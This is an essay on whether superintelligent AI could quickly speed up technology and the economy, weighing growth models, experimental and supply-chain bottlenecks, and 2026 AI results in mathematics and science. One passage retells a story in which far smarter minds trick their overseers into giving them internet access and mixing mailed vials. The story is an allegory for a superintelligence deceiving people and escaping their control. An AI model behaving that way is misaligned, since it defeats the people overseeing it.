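# Could superintelligent AI rapidly speed up technology and the economy? Experiments, capital and supply chains as limits

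## The question and the economics it rests on

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. If people build it, how soon would the rest of the world change? The economy would grow much faster only after new medicines, machines and sources of energy had been developed and produced in large numbers. Some researchers expect decades of progress to arrive within a few years, while most economists expect growth to rise by a few percentage points at best. Nearly all of them agree that technology needs experiments, factories and materials as well as ideas. They disagree about how far better thinking can substitute for those things, and about how fast factories and the supply of materials could grow if machines did the work.

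In April 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel put the question to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had left Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, to found Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work (Patel is an investor in it). Patel said the big difference between today and 1750 is technology, and asked why AIs wouldn't just invent what humans would have invented by 2050. Erdil answered that producing such things takes a lot of infrastructure. Patel objected that the infrastructure comes after the technology. Besiroglu disagreed, saying that invention happens alongside the build-up of capital, meaning things made to produce other things, such as machines, factories, power plants and chips.

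Erdil's example was Edison's light bulb, which rests on the simple idea that things glow when they get hot. But Edison spent a long time testing filaments to find one that lasted and gave more light for the heat it wasted. When he had a good bulb, around 1880, American homes had no electricity, so he had to build power plants and run lines to the houses before anyone could use it. Besiroglu gave a similar account of solar panels, whose present design nobody had sketched twenty years earlier.

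Patel's word "invent" combines three claims: that AI could discover the principles of future technology, that it could produce working designs, and that it could get them built at scale. The principle of the light bulb can be worked out by thought alone. Designing the bulb took trials, though a good enough theory of materials might have spared Edison some of them. Lighting a city took copper, boilers, crews and money, which a better understanding of filaments would not have supplied. Someone can therefore accept that AI could discover the principles and still expect daily life to change slowly.

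The example supports Erdil's argument less than it first seems to. It shows that these steps were distinct and that each took time and money in the 1880s. It doesn't show how long they would take if machines ran the trials and dug the trenches, and Erdil himself is optimistic on that point.

Parts of the conversation are also out of date. Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept even slightly interesting to a mathematician. By August 2026, Binder (2026) reported in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI systems had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems, and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Erdil's answer to Patel still holds, because it is about how good reasoning would affect an economy once someone has it.

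### Three answers

Some people think intelligence is the main limit on technology and growth, and that the rest would follow quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued for this view in *You Better Mechanize*, his reply to the podcast. He called it absurd to say, as Besiroglu had, that a shortage of good reasoning isn't what holds the world back. He granted that other bottlenecks exist, but asked how anyone upgrades a supply chain except by reasoning well about it, and wrote that "good reasoning doesn't only solve bottlenecks, it's the only thing that ever does". He cited as evidence the large share of their lives and wealth that people put into education. This is good evidence that reasoning is valuable, but weaker evidence that a vast amount of it would be enough. Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", has listed factors that would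 slow such a country down.

Erdil and Besiroglu hold that automating the whole economy would bring explosive growth, but that intelligence alone would not be enough. Full automation means that AI and robots can do every job production needs, at no more than the cost of a human worker. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its highest earlier level by at least 30 percent, roughly ten times the usual pace. Measuring from the highest earlier level excludes mere recovery from a crash. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. In a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued against picturing AI's economic effect as the work of brilliant researchers in a data centre. Erdil said that automating mathematics would not by itself yield a flood of exotic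 technology, because mathematics, though science may well depend on it, is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks. Barnett expected most of the value to come from AI doing ordinary work across the economy. He was only 70 to 80 percent sure that AI as good as humans at everything, and cheap to run, would bring 30 percent growth.

Others, including many economists, think bottlenecks will keep growth gradual. In *The Great Inflection* (2023), by Clancy and Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of explosive growth once AI can do most or all human tasks, while Besiroglu gave 65 percent. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" rather than one decisive obstacle. These included crops that take a season to grow, jobs that nobody has written down in a form a machine can learn from, licences, planning permission, and audiences who want human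 performers. He also noted that growth in the United States stayed near 2 percent a year while electricity, the chemical industry and the computer each transformed the material world. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, thinks automating intelligence could speed up growth, but that the slowest remaining tasks would hold back the acceleration.

Erdil and Besiroglu reject the mechanism Mowshowitz relies on but, like him, expect very fast growth. Mowshowitz found it baffling that they list so many bottlenecks and still assert growth of 30 percent a year. These claims are consistent, because most of the bottlenecks they list are things an economy can make more of if it has the workers, and full automation supplies the workers. As Erdil put it, "you need to scale everything at once". Clancy could agree with that, but he doubts that everything will scale.

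### Inputs and output

Economists state these disagreements with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard one:

$$Y = A L^{\alpha} K^{1-\alpha}$$

$Y$ is output, $L$ is labour and $K$ is capital. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how strongly output responds to labour. With $\alpha$ set at 0.7, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.7 percent, and 1 percent more capital raises it by about 0.3 percent. Doubling capital while labour stays the same multiplies output by $2^{0.3}$, or about 1.23, while doubling both doubles output.

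The remaining letter, $A$, is total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined. Statisticians can't observe it directly, so they work out how much growth the added labour and capital explain and attribute the rest to $A$. If labour grows by 1 percent in a year and capital by 3 percent, together they explain 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 percentage points of output growth. If output grew by 3 percent that year, the other 1.4 points are attributed to $A$. Better technology raises $A$, but so do better management and policy.

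In today's economy, investment can raise $K$ quickly, but $L$ grows only as fast as the population. AI that can replace a worker would let firms buy more $L$. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that enough computing to match one human brain cost about $15,000 at prices from around 2023. With that number in their model, output grows by more than 30 percent a year if the economy invests at least a fifth of what it makes, even if $A$ doesn't improve. A fifth is an ordinary saving rate. The $15,000 estimate is the doubtful part, because it assumes software as efficient as the brain and covers computing and electricity but not a robot's body.

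What the formula above cannot express is how badly a shortage of one input hurts. Inputs are complements if they need each other, so that more of one helps little while the other stays scarce. Besiroglu's own example was an AI that designs products, which is far more useful to a firm that can build prototypes quickly. Inputs are substitutes if one can do the other's job. The usual way to put a number on this is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula, or CES, here for two inputs:

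$$Y = \left(a X_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a) X_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$X_1$ and $X_2$ are the amounts of the two inputs, say design work and construction work, and $a$ is the weight of the first, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are complements when $\sigma$ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes a product of powers like the one for $L$ and $K$.

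Small differences in $\sigma$ matter a great deal when one input races ahead. Take equal weights, start with both inputs and output at 1, and then multiply design work while construction stays where it was:

| Design work multiplied by | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| any amount, without limit | never above 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

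With $\sigma$ at 0.5, unlimited free design work at most doubles output. This is the case against expecting intelligence alone to transform the economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite the economist Alwyn Young's estimate that the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.4 to 0.5. That would put the economy in the left-hand column, though *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) cautions that earlier estimates of this kind come from traditional capital, not from AI.

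But $\sigma$ matters only when inputs grow unevenly. If design work and construction work both increase a hundredfold, so does output in every column. Erdil and Besiroglu can therefore believe in both strong complements and explosive growth, as long as no important input lags behind the others. They also object, with some justification, that arguments about bottlenecks usually come without numbers. To forecast the effect of bottlenecks, one has to specify which tasks stay unautomated, their share of the economy, how low $\sigma$ is, and how much output rises when displaced workers move into the remaining tasks.

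### Growth rates and doubling times

A growing quantity doubles in a time equal to 0.69 divided by its continuous yearly growth rate (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). The rates that come up most often in this debate look like this:

| Continuous growth rate | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 10 percent a year | 7 years | 2.7 times |
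| 30 percent a year | 2.3 years | 20 times |
| 70 percent a year | 1 year | 1,100 times |

"Continuous" means that growth compounds at every moment. Official statistics compare one year with the next, which gives somewhat different figures when growth is fast. An economy that grows 30 percent from one year to the next doubles every 2.6 years and is about 14 times as large after a decade. The bottom row shows roughly the pace Binder thinks a fully automated economy could reach.

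We can use these numbers to translate Patel's question roughly into growth rates. At 2 percent a year, output per person would rise by about 64 percent over the 25 years from 2025 to 2050. At 30 percent a year, the same rise would take just under two years. Clancy similarly calculated that ten years of 20 percent growth would contain about 90 years of progress at the old pace, and 90 years were enough to go from covered wagons to rocket ships. Both calculations use output as a stand-in for technology, which is only roughly right because an economy could also grow for a while by making more of what it already makes.

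Erdil also complains that when economists hear that growth might reach 30 percent, they ask how much better a haircut or a restaurant meal could get. He says this is an objection to a level of output, and would apply equally to slow growth that went on for long enough. His logic is right, but an economy growing at 30 percent would reach any such ceiling within years instead of centuries, so ceilings affect how long that growth could last.

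All the rates in the table are exponential: the growth rate stays the same, and each doubling takes as long as the last. In faster-than-exponential growth the rate itself rises with the size of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu write this as

$$\frac{dY}{dt} \sim Y^{c}, \quad c > 1$$

where the left side is the speed at which output rises. With $c = 1$ growth is exponential. Take $c = 2$ and a starting rate of 2 percent, and the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that a little over 6. On paper output becomes infinite after 50 years. Real economies would hit some limit first, so the useful part of the result is the shape of the path. Growth in this example is still only 4 percent a year at the halfway point, and it passes 30 percent in the last four years.

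According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report by Tom Davidson, growth accelerated over the long run because more output supported more people, who produced more ideas and more output. That loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when extra wealth stopped leading to larger populations. If AI can do the work, extra wealth can again buy extra workers, which could restart the loop.

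Whether the loop then runs away depends on returns to scale, that is, on whether doubling every input more than doubles output. Two identical factories make twice as much as one. But an idea that improves the first factory improves the second for free, so an economy that doubles its factories and also finds new ideas should more than double. Against this, ideas get harder to find. In the formula Erdil and Besiroglu use for an automated economy, growth is faster than exponential if

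$$\beta + \frac{\lambda}{\phi} > 1$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly output responds to capital, which now includes the AI workers. The fraction $\lambda/\phi$ is the gain from more research effort, $\lambda$, divided by the speed at which ideas get harder to find, $\phi$. The value used for this fraction, about 0.32, comes from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the US economy. If doubling capital doubles output, $\beta$ is 1 and the sum $\beta + \lambda/\phi$ is about 1.32.

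Critics distrust any conclusion that depends on an exponent in this way. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls the explosive forecasts a trivial consequence of "knife-edge" mathematics, because diminishing returns make growth settle down if the exponent is slightly below the threshold, while output goes to infinity if it is slightly above. On Erdil and Besiroglu's own numbers, the threshold is not so close, since $\beta$ would have to fall from 1 to below 0.68 before the result failed. A fixed input such as land could lower $\beta$, and so could any essential job that machines turn out to be unable to do. The size of that job's effect would depend on the elasticity of substitution.

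## What can be worked out by reasoning alone

Edison tested filaments because nobody in 1880 could predict which ones would last. The more a superintelligence could infer from observations people have already made, the more such tests it could skip. If it could infer nearly everything, lab work would barely slow technology down. The best-known case for a mind that needs little data is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about superintelligence since the early 2000s.

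### Physics from a flickering sky

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day stars start to brighten or dim, one every second, and people read the changes as a string of bits. After about five hours they notice that the string almost repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests a picture with rows of 512 cells and 32 bits in each cell. The signal stops after a month and a half and 4.2 million bits. After years of work on this picture, two theories remain. One treats it as a view of objects in a five-dimensional space, the other as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to the state of their neighbours. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and its first 128 bits rule out the automaton. After the third, people have to make a major revision to the physics they have inferred, but later pictures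 bring few surprises.

Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still rank Newton's theory higher, but relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

Yudkowsky states a limit on learning from data, which is that one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Ten bits can pick out one possibility among 1,024 equally likely ones, and 500 bits can pick out one among $2^{500}$. One defender of the webcam claim, crediting Yudkowsky for the figure, said the laws of physics take only about 500 bits to write down. An uncompressed frame from a basic webcam, with 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per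 pixel, holds more than 7 million bits. The limit therefore doesn't prevent someone from working out the laws from a single frame, provided that enough of its pixels would look different under different candidate laws.

The story is fiction, and its author decided what the humans could infer. Even so, their progress depends heavily on new data. After ten years of thought, a planet of geniuses couldn't choose between the two theories until 128 new bits arrived. By the end, the humans have talked the aliens into giving them internet access, have read a few alien physics papers, "learning far more from their experiments than they had", and have tricked an alien into mixing vials that arrived in the mail. They think far better and faster than the aliens, but they still rely on the aliens' experiments and physical help.

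### Three frames of an apple

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal grants in a long reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), that a superintelligence would learn a lot from a few frames. Two frames of a turning apple could reveal that the world has three dimensions, because points near the middle of the apple shift more than points at its edge, and skin disappears on one side while new skin appears on the other. A third frame would suggest acceleration. But the gains shrink quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing.

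The trouble with gravity is that the telling effects are tiny. Newton's law says that all masses attract each other, apples included. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2} = \frac{6.67 \times 10^{-11} \times 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12} \text{ newtons}$$

The gravitational attraction between two apples would move each one a little over a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, while one webcam pixel covers about half a millimetre. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a case to keep out moving air. On video, two apples fall side by side without visibly moving together, which titotal notes looks like evidence against Newton's theory.

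The fall isn't much more help. If the apple's heights in the three frames are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and the frames are $\Delta t$ apart, they give one estimate of its acceleration, $(x_3 - 2x_2 + x_1)/\Delta t^2$. That number would be the same if a distant planet were pulling the apple, if the apple were in a rocket that was speeding up, or if things in that world just accelerated downwards. Newton's law predicts that gravity gets stronger as the apple drops, but only by about three parts in ten million over a metre. Relativity's corrections at the Earth's surface are even smaller, under one part in a billion. Astronomers first saw the difference between Newton's and Einstein's predictions in the orbit of Mercury, which drifts by about an extra hundredth of a degree each century.

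Several readers defended Yudkowsky in the comments. One, who declined to defend the three-frame claim itself, argued that Newton's formula also holds approximately under relativity, so confirming it wouldn't favour Newton. The choice would then depend on which theory is simpler to state from scratch, and a mind used to curved geometry might find relativity just as simple. titotal conceded this for someone who knows what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but not for someone who has seen only three frames. Another reader pointed out that any theory of the video must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which takes far more bits than the laws do.

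Yudkowsky is probably right that relativity would be somewhere on the list. A list of candidate laws isn't much use for building things, though, because an engineer who has relativity as one possibility among thousands doesn't know whether to correct the clocks on a navigation satellite. But titotal accepts that no real AI would have so little to go on. It would start with the whole scientific literature, so for technology, the important thing is what the literature leaves out.

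### A staircase and a pan of water

Erdil told Patel that the real world has so much richness and detail that "you just can't reason about it. You need to see it." He doesn't expect this to keep growth slow, because an automated economy could collect data and run experiments on a much larger scale.

Patel offered the Big Bang as an example. He said that someone could perhaps have deduced it from first principles, but in practice the Second World War advanced radio, which led to radio telescopes, which picked up the microwave glow left by the Big Bang. Reasoning contributed more than this account suggests. In 1927, Georges Lemaître derived an expanding universe from Einstein's equations and early measurements of galaxies, and theorists predicted the glow in 1948, before radio astronomers found it by accident in the 1960s. Theory had not settled the dispute between the Big Bang and a rival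 theory in which the universe had no beginning, but the telescope observations did.

John Salvatier's essay *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* (2017) makes Erdil's point with a set of basement stairs. The stairs are two long parallel boards with steps fixed between them on brackets. The long boards need angled cuts at both ends, and trigonometry gives the angle. If the stairs climb 18 centimetres for every 25 they run forward, it is $\arctan(18/25)$, or about 36 degrees. But lumber warps as it dries, so the boards aren't straight, and a line drawn at the correct angle to one part of the edge is wrong for the next. Screws that go in slightly crooked pull the brackets off their marks. Guide holes would have prevented this, but they can't be drilled afterwards in the same place because a new screw follows the old hole, so each bracket has to move by an inch or so. Screws longer than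 two inches come out through the top of the step. When Salvatier built another staircase with his father, he wanted to compute the angle, but his father wanted to trace it on the wood, which is more accurate because it allows for the shape of the actual board.

A superintelligence could probably know most of this before it touched any wood. Carpenters have often written that lumber warps, screws wander and guide holes help. It couldn't learn from books how this particular board has warped, but looking along the board's edge takes only a few seconds. The father's method also shows that a good procedure can make this missing fact unnecessary, since someone who traces the cut never has to measure the warp.

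Salvatier's other example, boiling water, is harder to dismiss. The temperature at which water boils can vary from the familiar 100 degrees Celsius depending on what holds it. It is higher in a glass pot than in a metal one. Cleaning the glass with sulfuric acid first makes the water get hotter still and then boil in little explosions. A drop of water trapped between two other liquids can reach 300 degrees without boiling. Nobody in 1800 could have looked this up. But physicists can now explain it, because a bubble needs somewhere to start and clean, smooth surfaces offer few places. A much better theorist in 1800 might therefore have predicted some of it from what people already knew about liquids.

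Venkatesh Rao argues the opposite in *Does Reality Have a Surprising Lack of Detail?*, using a detailed video generated by code short enough to fit in a tweet. He is right that simple rules can produce intricate results, as many examples in physics show. Still, running such code is much easier than working it out from the video.

### Where more intelligence stops helping

These arguments mix together several obstacles, and intelligence helps with some of them much more than others.

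One is that the evidence may fit more than one theory, as with the planet and the rocket. A better mind would think of more candidate theories, notice where their predictions differ and choose the experiment that would tell them apart soonest. But it could not tell them apart using data that fits them all. People usually choose the simplest theory that fits. That has worked well in fundamental physics, where the laws turned out to be short. It is a worse guide in biology, because evolution does not select mechanisms for being simple to describe.

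Another obstacle is the amount of computation required. Since the 1920s, physicists have known the equations that govern electrons in ordinary materials, and in principle the properties of any filament follow from them. But an exact description of $n$ interacting particles, each with two possible states, takes $2^n$ numbers. For 50 particles that is about a million billion, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A commenter on titotal's post made a similar point about the theory of quarks, whose elegant equation nobody knows how to solve in general, though an approximation on a grid works in many cases.

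More intelligence should let engineers work out much more by reasoning alone, because they rarely need an exact answer and a clever approximation can replace years of trials. But some problems have mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. For example, when a program sorts a list by comparing two items at a time, each comparison in the worst case rules out no more than half of the remaining possible orders, much like the limit Yudkowsky gives for a bit of data. Even a smarter AI therefore can't find a method of this kind that always sorts a million items in fewer than 18 million comparisons.

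Chaos is less forgiving. In a chaotic system small errors keep multiplying until they swamp the prediction. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that the forecaster knows today's temperatures to within 0.01 degrees. After $t$ days the error is

$$0.01 \times 2^{t/2} \text{ degrees}$$

Suppose a weather forecast starts with a temperature error of 0.01 degrees, and the error doubles every two days. After 20 days it reaches about 10 degrees, which makes the forecast worthless. Thermometers a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast to 40 days, and thermometers a million times as accurate would extend it to 60. A perfect understanding of the atmosphere wouldn't change these numbers, since the error comes from the starting measurements. This limit matters less for technology because engineers seldom need such forecasts.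 A pilot in turbulence corrects for each gust as it comes instead of predicting them all, and designers try to build machines in which small errors die out.

Other facts have never been recorded, such as the warp of a board or the things an experienced doctor checks first. Anthropic reports that when a research team working with the Undiagnosed Diseases Network tried Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on rare diseases, its approach to diagnosis differed substantially from a clinician's. The team interviewed an expert, wrote down the procedure step by step and taught it to Claude, which then performed well. Thinking harder is a poor substitute for an interview like that. But the interview took little effort, and once the steps are written down, every copy of the model can use them. Factory workers' knowledge is slower to collect because they often can't put it into words.

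### Proofs and physics problems in 2026

Pure mathematics avoids most of these obstacles. The axioms are known exactly and there is nothing to measure, although searching for a proof can still take a lot of computing. This is the field where we should most expect reasoning to achieve great things without experiments, as it did in 2026.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how far the number of primes can stray from a known estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A group of independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checkers. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*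 (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. No version is short enough for a person to read, and Alpöge's attempt to write one ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

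Theoretical physics is more closely tied to the physical world. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked experts for 50 unpublished research problems with answers that are easy to check and hard to guess. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, allowed to search the web and write its own scripts, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. In several cases the graders first marked it wrong and then found that the expert's solution contained the error. Without web access it still solved 46, which suggests it had memorised much of the physics literature. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) similarly found, after experts re-graded the answers, that models had nearly reached the maximum score on the leading physics benchmarks and that some of the grading was faulty.

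The one problem that no model solved gave a curve and asked for the equation behind it. Going from the picture back to the rule is also the hard direction in Rao's example. A single problem is weak evidence, particularly since Chandra and colleagues admit that its solution involved some play on the wording. Their more important, broader observation is that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in physics, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something one can compute. In their experience, current agents have poor taste in problems and are bad at switching to an easier problem when the original proves too hard. As of October, they had seen no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by autonomous agents. *PHYRD* (2026), which includes 43 problems that change the assumptions of a published derivation, found that models failed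 on theoretical structure and missing arguments as well as on algebra.

Taste may well improve with better models, and it doesn't require a laboratory, so we can infer little from these weaknesses about what a superintelligence could do. But they explain why a system can be better at calculation than most physicists and not yet have transformed physics.

### From proofs to machines

Even a great theorem can be of little use to an engineer. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite values after a finite time. Aircraft designers use these equations every day, but the proof won't help them design a better wing, because real air consists of molecules and the equations stop describing it long before anything becomes infinite. Designers still use wind tunnels because they lack the computing power to simulate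 turbulence in detail.

Biology offers a better test of whether people leave evidence unused. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude agents, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists, searched existing DNA data and found an enzyme system that nobody had described in print. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), the agents had come across an unusual DNA pattern in the genetic code of viruses. The credit is disputed, and a University of Copenhagen expert says the finding matches work his team had been sharing with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

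The sequences were already in databases, which supports Yudkowsky's view that people extract too little from the data they have. But in early October the system's function was still unknown, and the history of CRISPR suggests why finding it may take longer. Researchers noticed CRISPR's odd repeats in 1987. In 2005 several groups saw that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and guessed that CRISPR was a defence against them. They could make that guess only because other people had sequenced those viruses, and it took an experiment, published in 2007, to show that they were right.

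The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude also designed small proteins that latch onto chosen targets, as many modern drugs do. Designing one from scratch has historically taken experts months per target. Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran existing open-source programs for designing and folding proteins, and screened the candidates, using up to 12,500 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips in a 48-hour session. Reasoning replaced a lot of laboratory work here, but the folding programs were trained on many thousands of protein structures that people had determined by experiment over half a century. A superintelligence would have that kind of data in some fields and very little of it in others.

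Mathematics also has an easy and reliable way to check results. An AI can try a million wrong proofs and lose only computing time, because a program will reject them all. Software comes close, since one can run it to see whether it works, and so do the parts of chip design that have good simulators. But a drug has to be tested in people over months or years, and a turbine blade may need thousands of hours of testing under heat and strain. Success in mathematics should therefore carry over best to fields where a computer can do the checking. Superintelligence could increase what computers can check by writing better simulators, but it would need measurements to find out whether those simulators were right.

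Edison's light bulb filament illustrates how far reasoning might go without experiments. Anyone with a table of melting points would now choose tungsten, which has the highest melting point of any metal. But tungsten is brittle, and William Coolidge at General Electric spent several years on trials before he could draw it into tough wire, around 1910. A superintelligence with today's metallurgy textbooks could probably plan Coolidge's process with few trials or none, because the books include his results and those of his successors. For a material nobody has made, it could narrow down the recipes by calculation but would then have to make samples.

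## How much faster research goes when only the thinking is sped up

A superintelligence could add an enormous amount of thinking to research, but the number of furnaces and test rigs for its experiments would grow much more slowly. Economists have a formula for how the speed of research depends on its inputs, and AI companies have begun to measure how much faster their own research goes when AI does much of the thinking.

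### Researchers, knowledge and equipment

Research uses people's time, equipment and existing knowledge to produce new knowledge. A common way to write its speed is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto R^{\lambda} A^{-\phi}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology, $A$, which for a whole economy means total factor productivity. $R$ is research effort, including equipment as well as researchers. As before, $\lambda$ is the gain from extra effort and $\phi$ is the speed at which ideas get harder to find. $\lambda$ is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. $\phi$ could in principle be negative, because existing knowledge helps researchers, since nobody could design a jet engine without thermodynamics. But earlier researchers have also made the easier discoveries. If $\phi$ is above zero, this second effect outweighs the first, and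 a team of constant size achieves a smaller percentage improvement each year.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found strong evidence that it is above zero. They estimated the effective number of American researchers by dividing the country's spending on research by the wage of a skilled worker. This number had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity was growing no faster. Output per researcher had therefore halved about every 13 years. Bloom and colleagues also looked at single fields, because the extra researchers might have gone into new fields and left the old ones no better staffed. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

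How much AI could speed up technology depends more on the ratio $\lambda/\phi$ than on $\phi$ alone. The ratio is the number of doublings of technology that eventually result from a lasting doubling of research effort. It is 0.32 for the American economy, as mentioned earlier. For chips it is about 5, because the number of researchers grew by roughly 7 percent a year while the density of transistors grew by 35 percent. Extra research effort still improved chips a great deal, even though ideas for better chips became much harder to find.

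With the ratio for the whole economy, a lasting tenfold rise in research effort would eventually raise productivity to about 2.1 times ($10^{0.32}$) what it would otherwise have been. A gain that large would take more than 70 years if productivity grew by 1 percent a year. But it happens only once, because growth jumps at first and then falls back as the easier discoveries run out. Research effort has to keep rising to keep growth high.

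### Research that speeds itself up

Automation can make research effort keep rising, because better technology then supplies more researchers. AI software is the simplest case. Let $S$ be the amount of AI work that one chip can do in a day. If AI does all the research on AI software, doubling $S$ doubles the number of researchers that the same chips can run, so $R$ grows in proportion to $S$:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{\lambda} S^{-\phi} = S^{\lambda - \phi}$$

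If $\lambda/\phi$ is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer, although progress never stops completely. The ratio for the whole economy is far below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether AI could rapidly improve its own software without more hardware, judges the ratio for AI software to be comfortably above 1, as long as a shortage of computing power doesn't slow the research.

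Better AI can also help design chips, and better chips can run more AI. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model research as a network in which progress in one sector speeds up progress in others. Higher output also speeds up research in their model, because a richer economy can pay for more chips and laboratories. Growth becomes explosive when these feedback loops together more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. Software can therefore contribute to explosive growth even if its own returns are too low to cause it alone.

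As a simplified example, suppose that doubling the amount of AI research yields 0.8 doublings of software efficiency, which is below the threshold of 1. Now suppose AI also does 5 percent of the work in chip research, so that doubling the amount of AI raises effort there by 0.05 doublings. With the ratio of 5 from Bloom's data, chips improve by 0.25 doublings. The amount of AI research equals software efficiency multiplied by computing power, so the two gains add up to 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 doublings, just above the threshold.

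In a simulation by Davidson and his co-authors, full automation of software research plus 5 percent automation elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, where output in the model becomes infinite. Small amounts of automation can have this effect only if more AI work can keep making up for the limited amount of human work, which requires an elasticity of substitution of at least 1. With a lower elasticity, the 95 percent of chip research that AI can't do would hold back the rest, and the extra 0.25 in the example would shrink towards zero as AI became more plentiful. A simulation like this also has to assume that the returns economists measured while research effort grew by a few percent a year still hold when effort multiplies within months. Better chip designs also add no computing power until factories make the chips.

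### Unlimited thinking on a fixed number of chips

Even fully automated software research needs computing power, because AI researchers find out whether an idea works mostly by training models with it. If the number of chips stays the same, they may have far more ideas than they can test.

Forethought examines this with the CES formula, giving equal weights to computing power, $K$, and thinking, $L$:

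$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$Y$ is the speed of software progress. The exponent $\rho$ is another way to write the elasticity of substitution: $\rho = (\sigma - 1)/\sigma$, so it is negative when the inputs are complements. Set both inputs to 1 today, which makes $Y$ equal to 1. Then keep $K$ at 1 and let $L$ grow without limit. Because $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero, and what remains is

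$$Y_{\max} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho} = 2^{1/|\rho|}$$

With $\rho = -0.2$ the ceiling is $2^5$, or 32 times today's speed. With $\rho = -0.5$ it is $2^2$, or 4 times. The speed on the way to the ceiling follows from the same formula:

| Thinking multiplied by | Speed if ρ = −0.5 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
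| any amount, without limit | never above 4 | never above 32 | no ceiling |

The exponent hardly matters for the first tenfold increase in thinking, but it matters more and more after that. A ceiling of 32 would still allow 32 years' worth of software progress in a year if ideas got no harder to find. Because they do get harder to find, a research programme stuck at its ceiling would gradually slow down.

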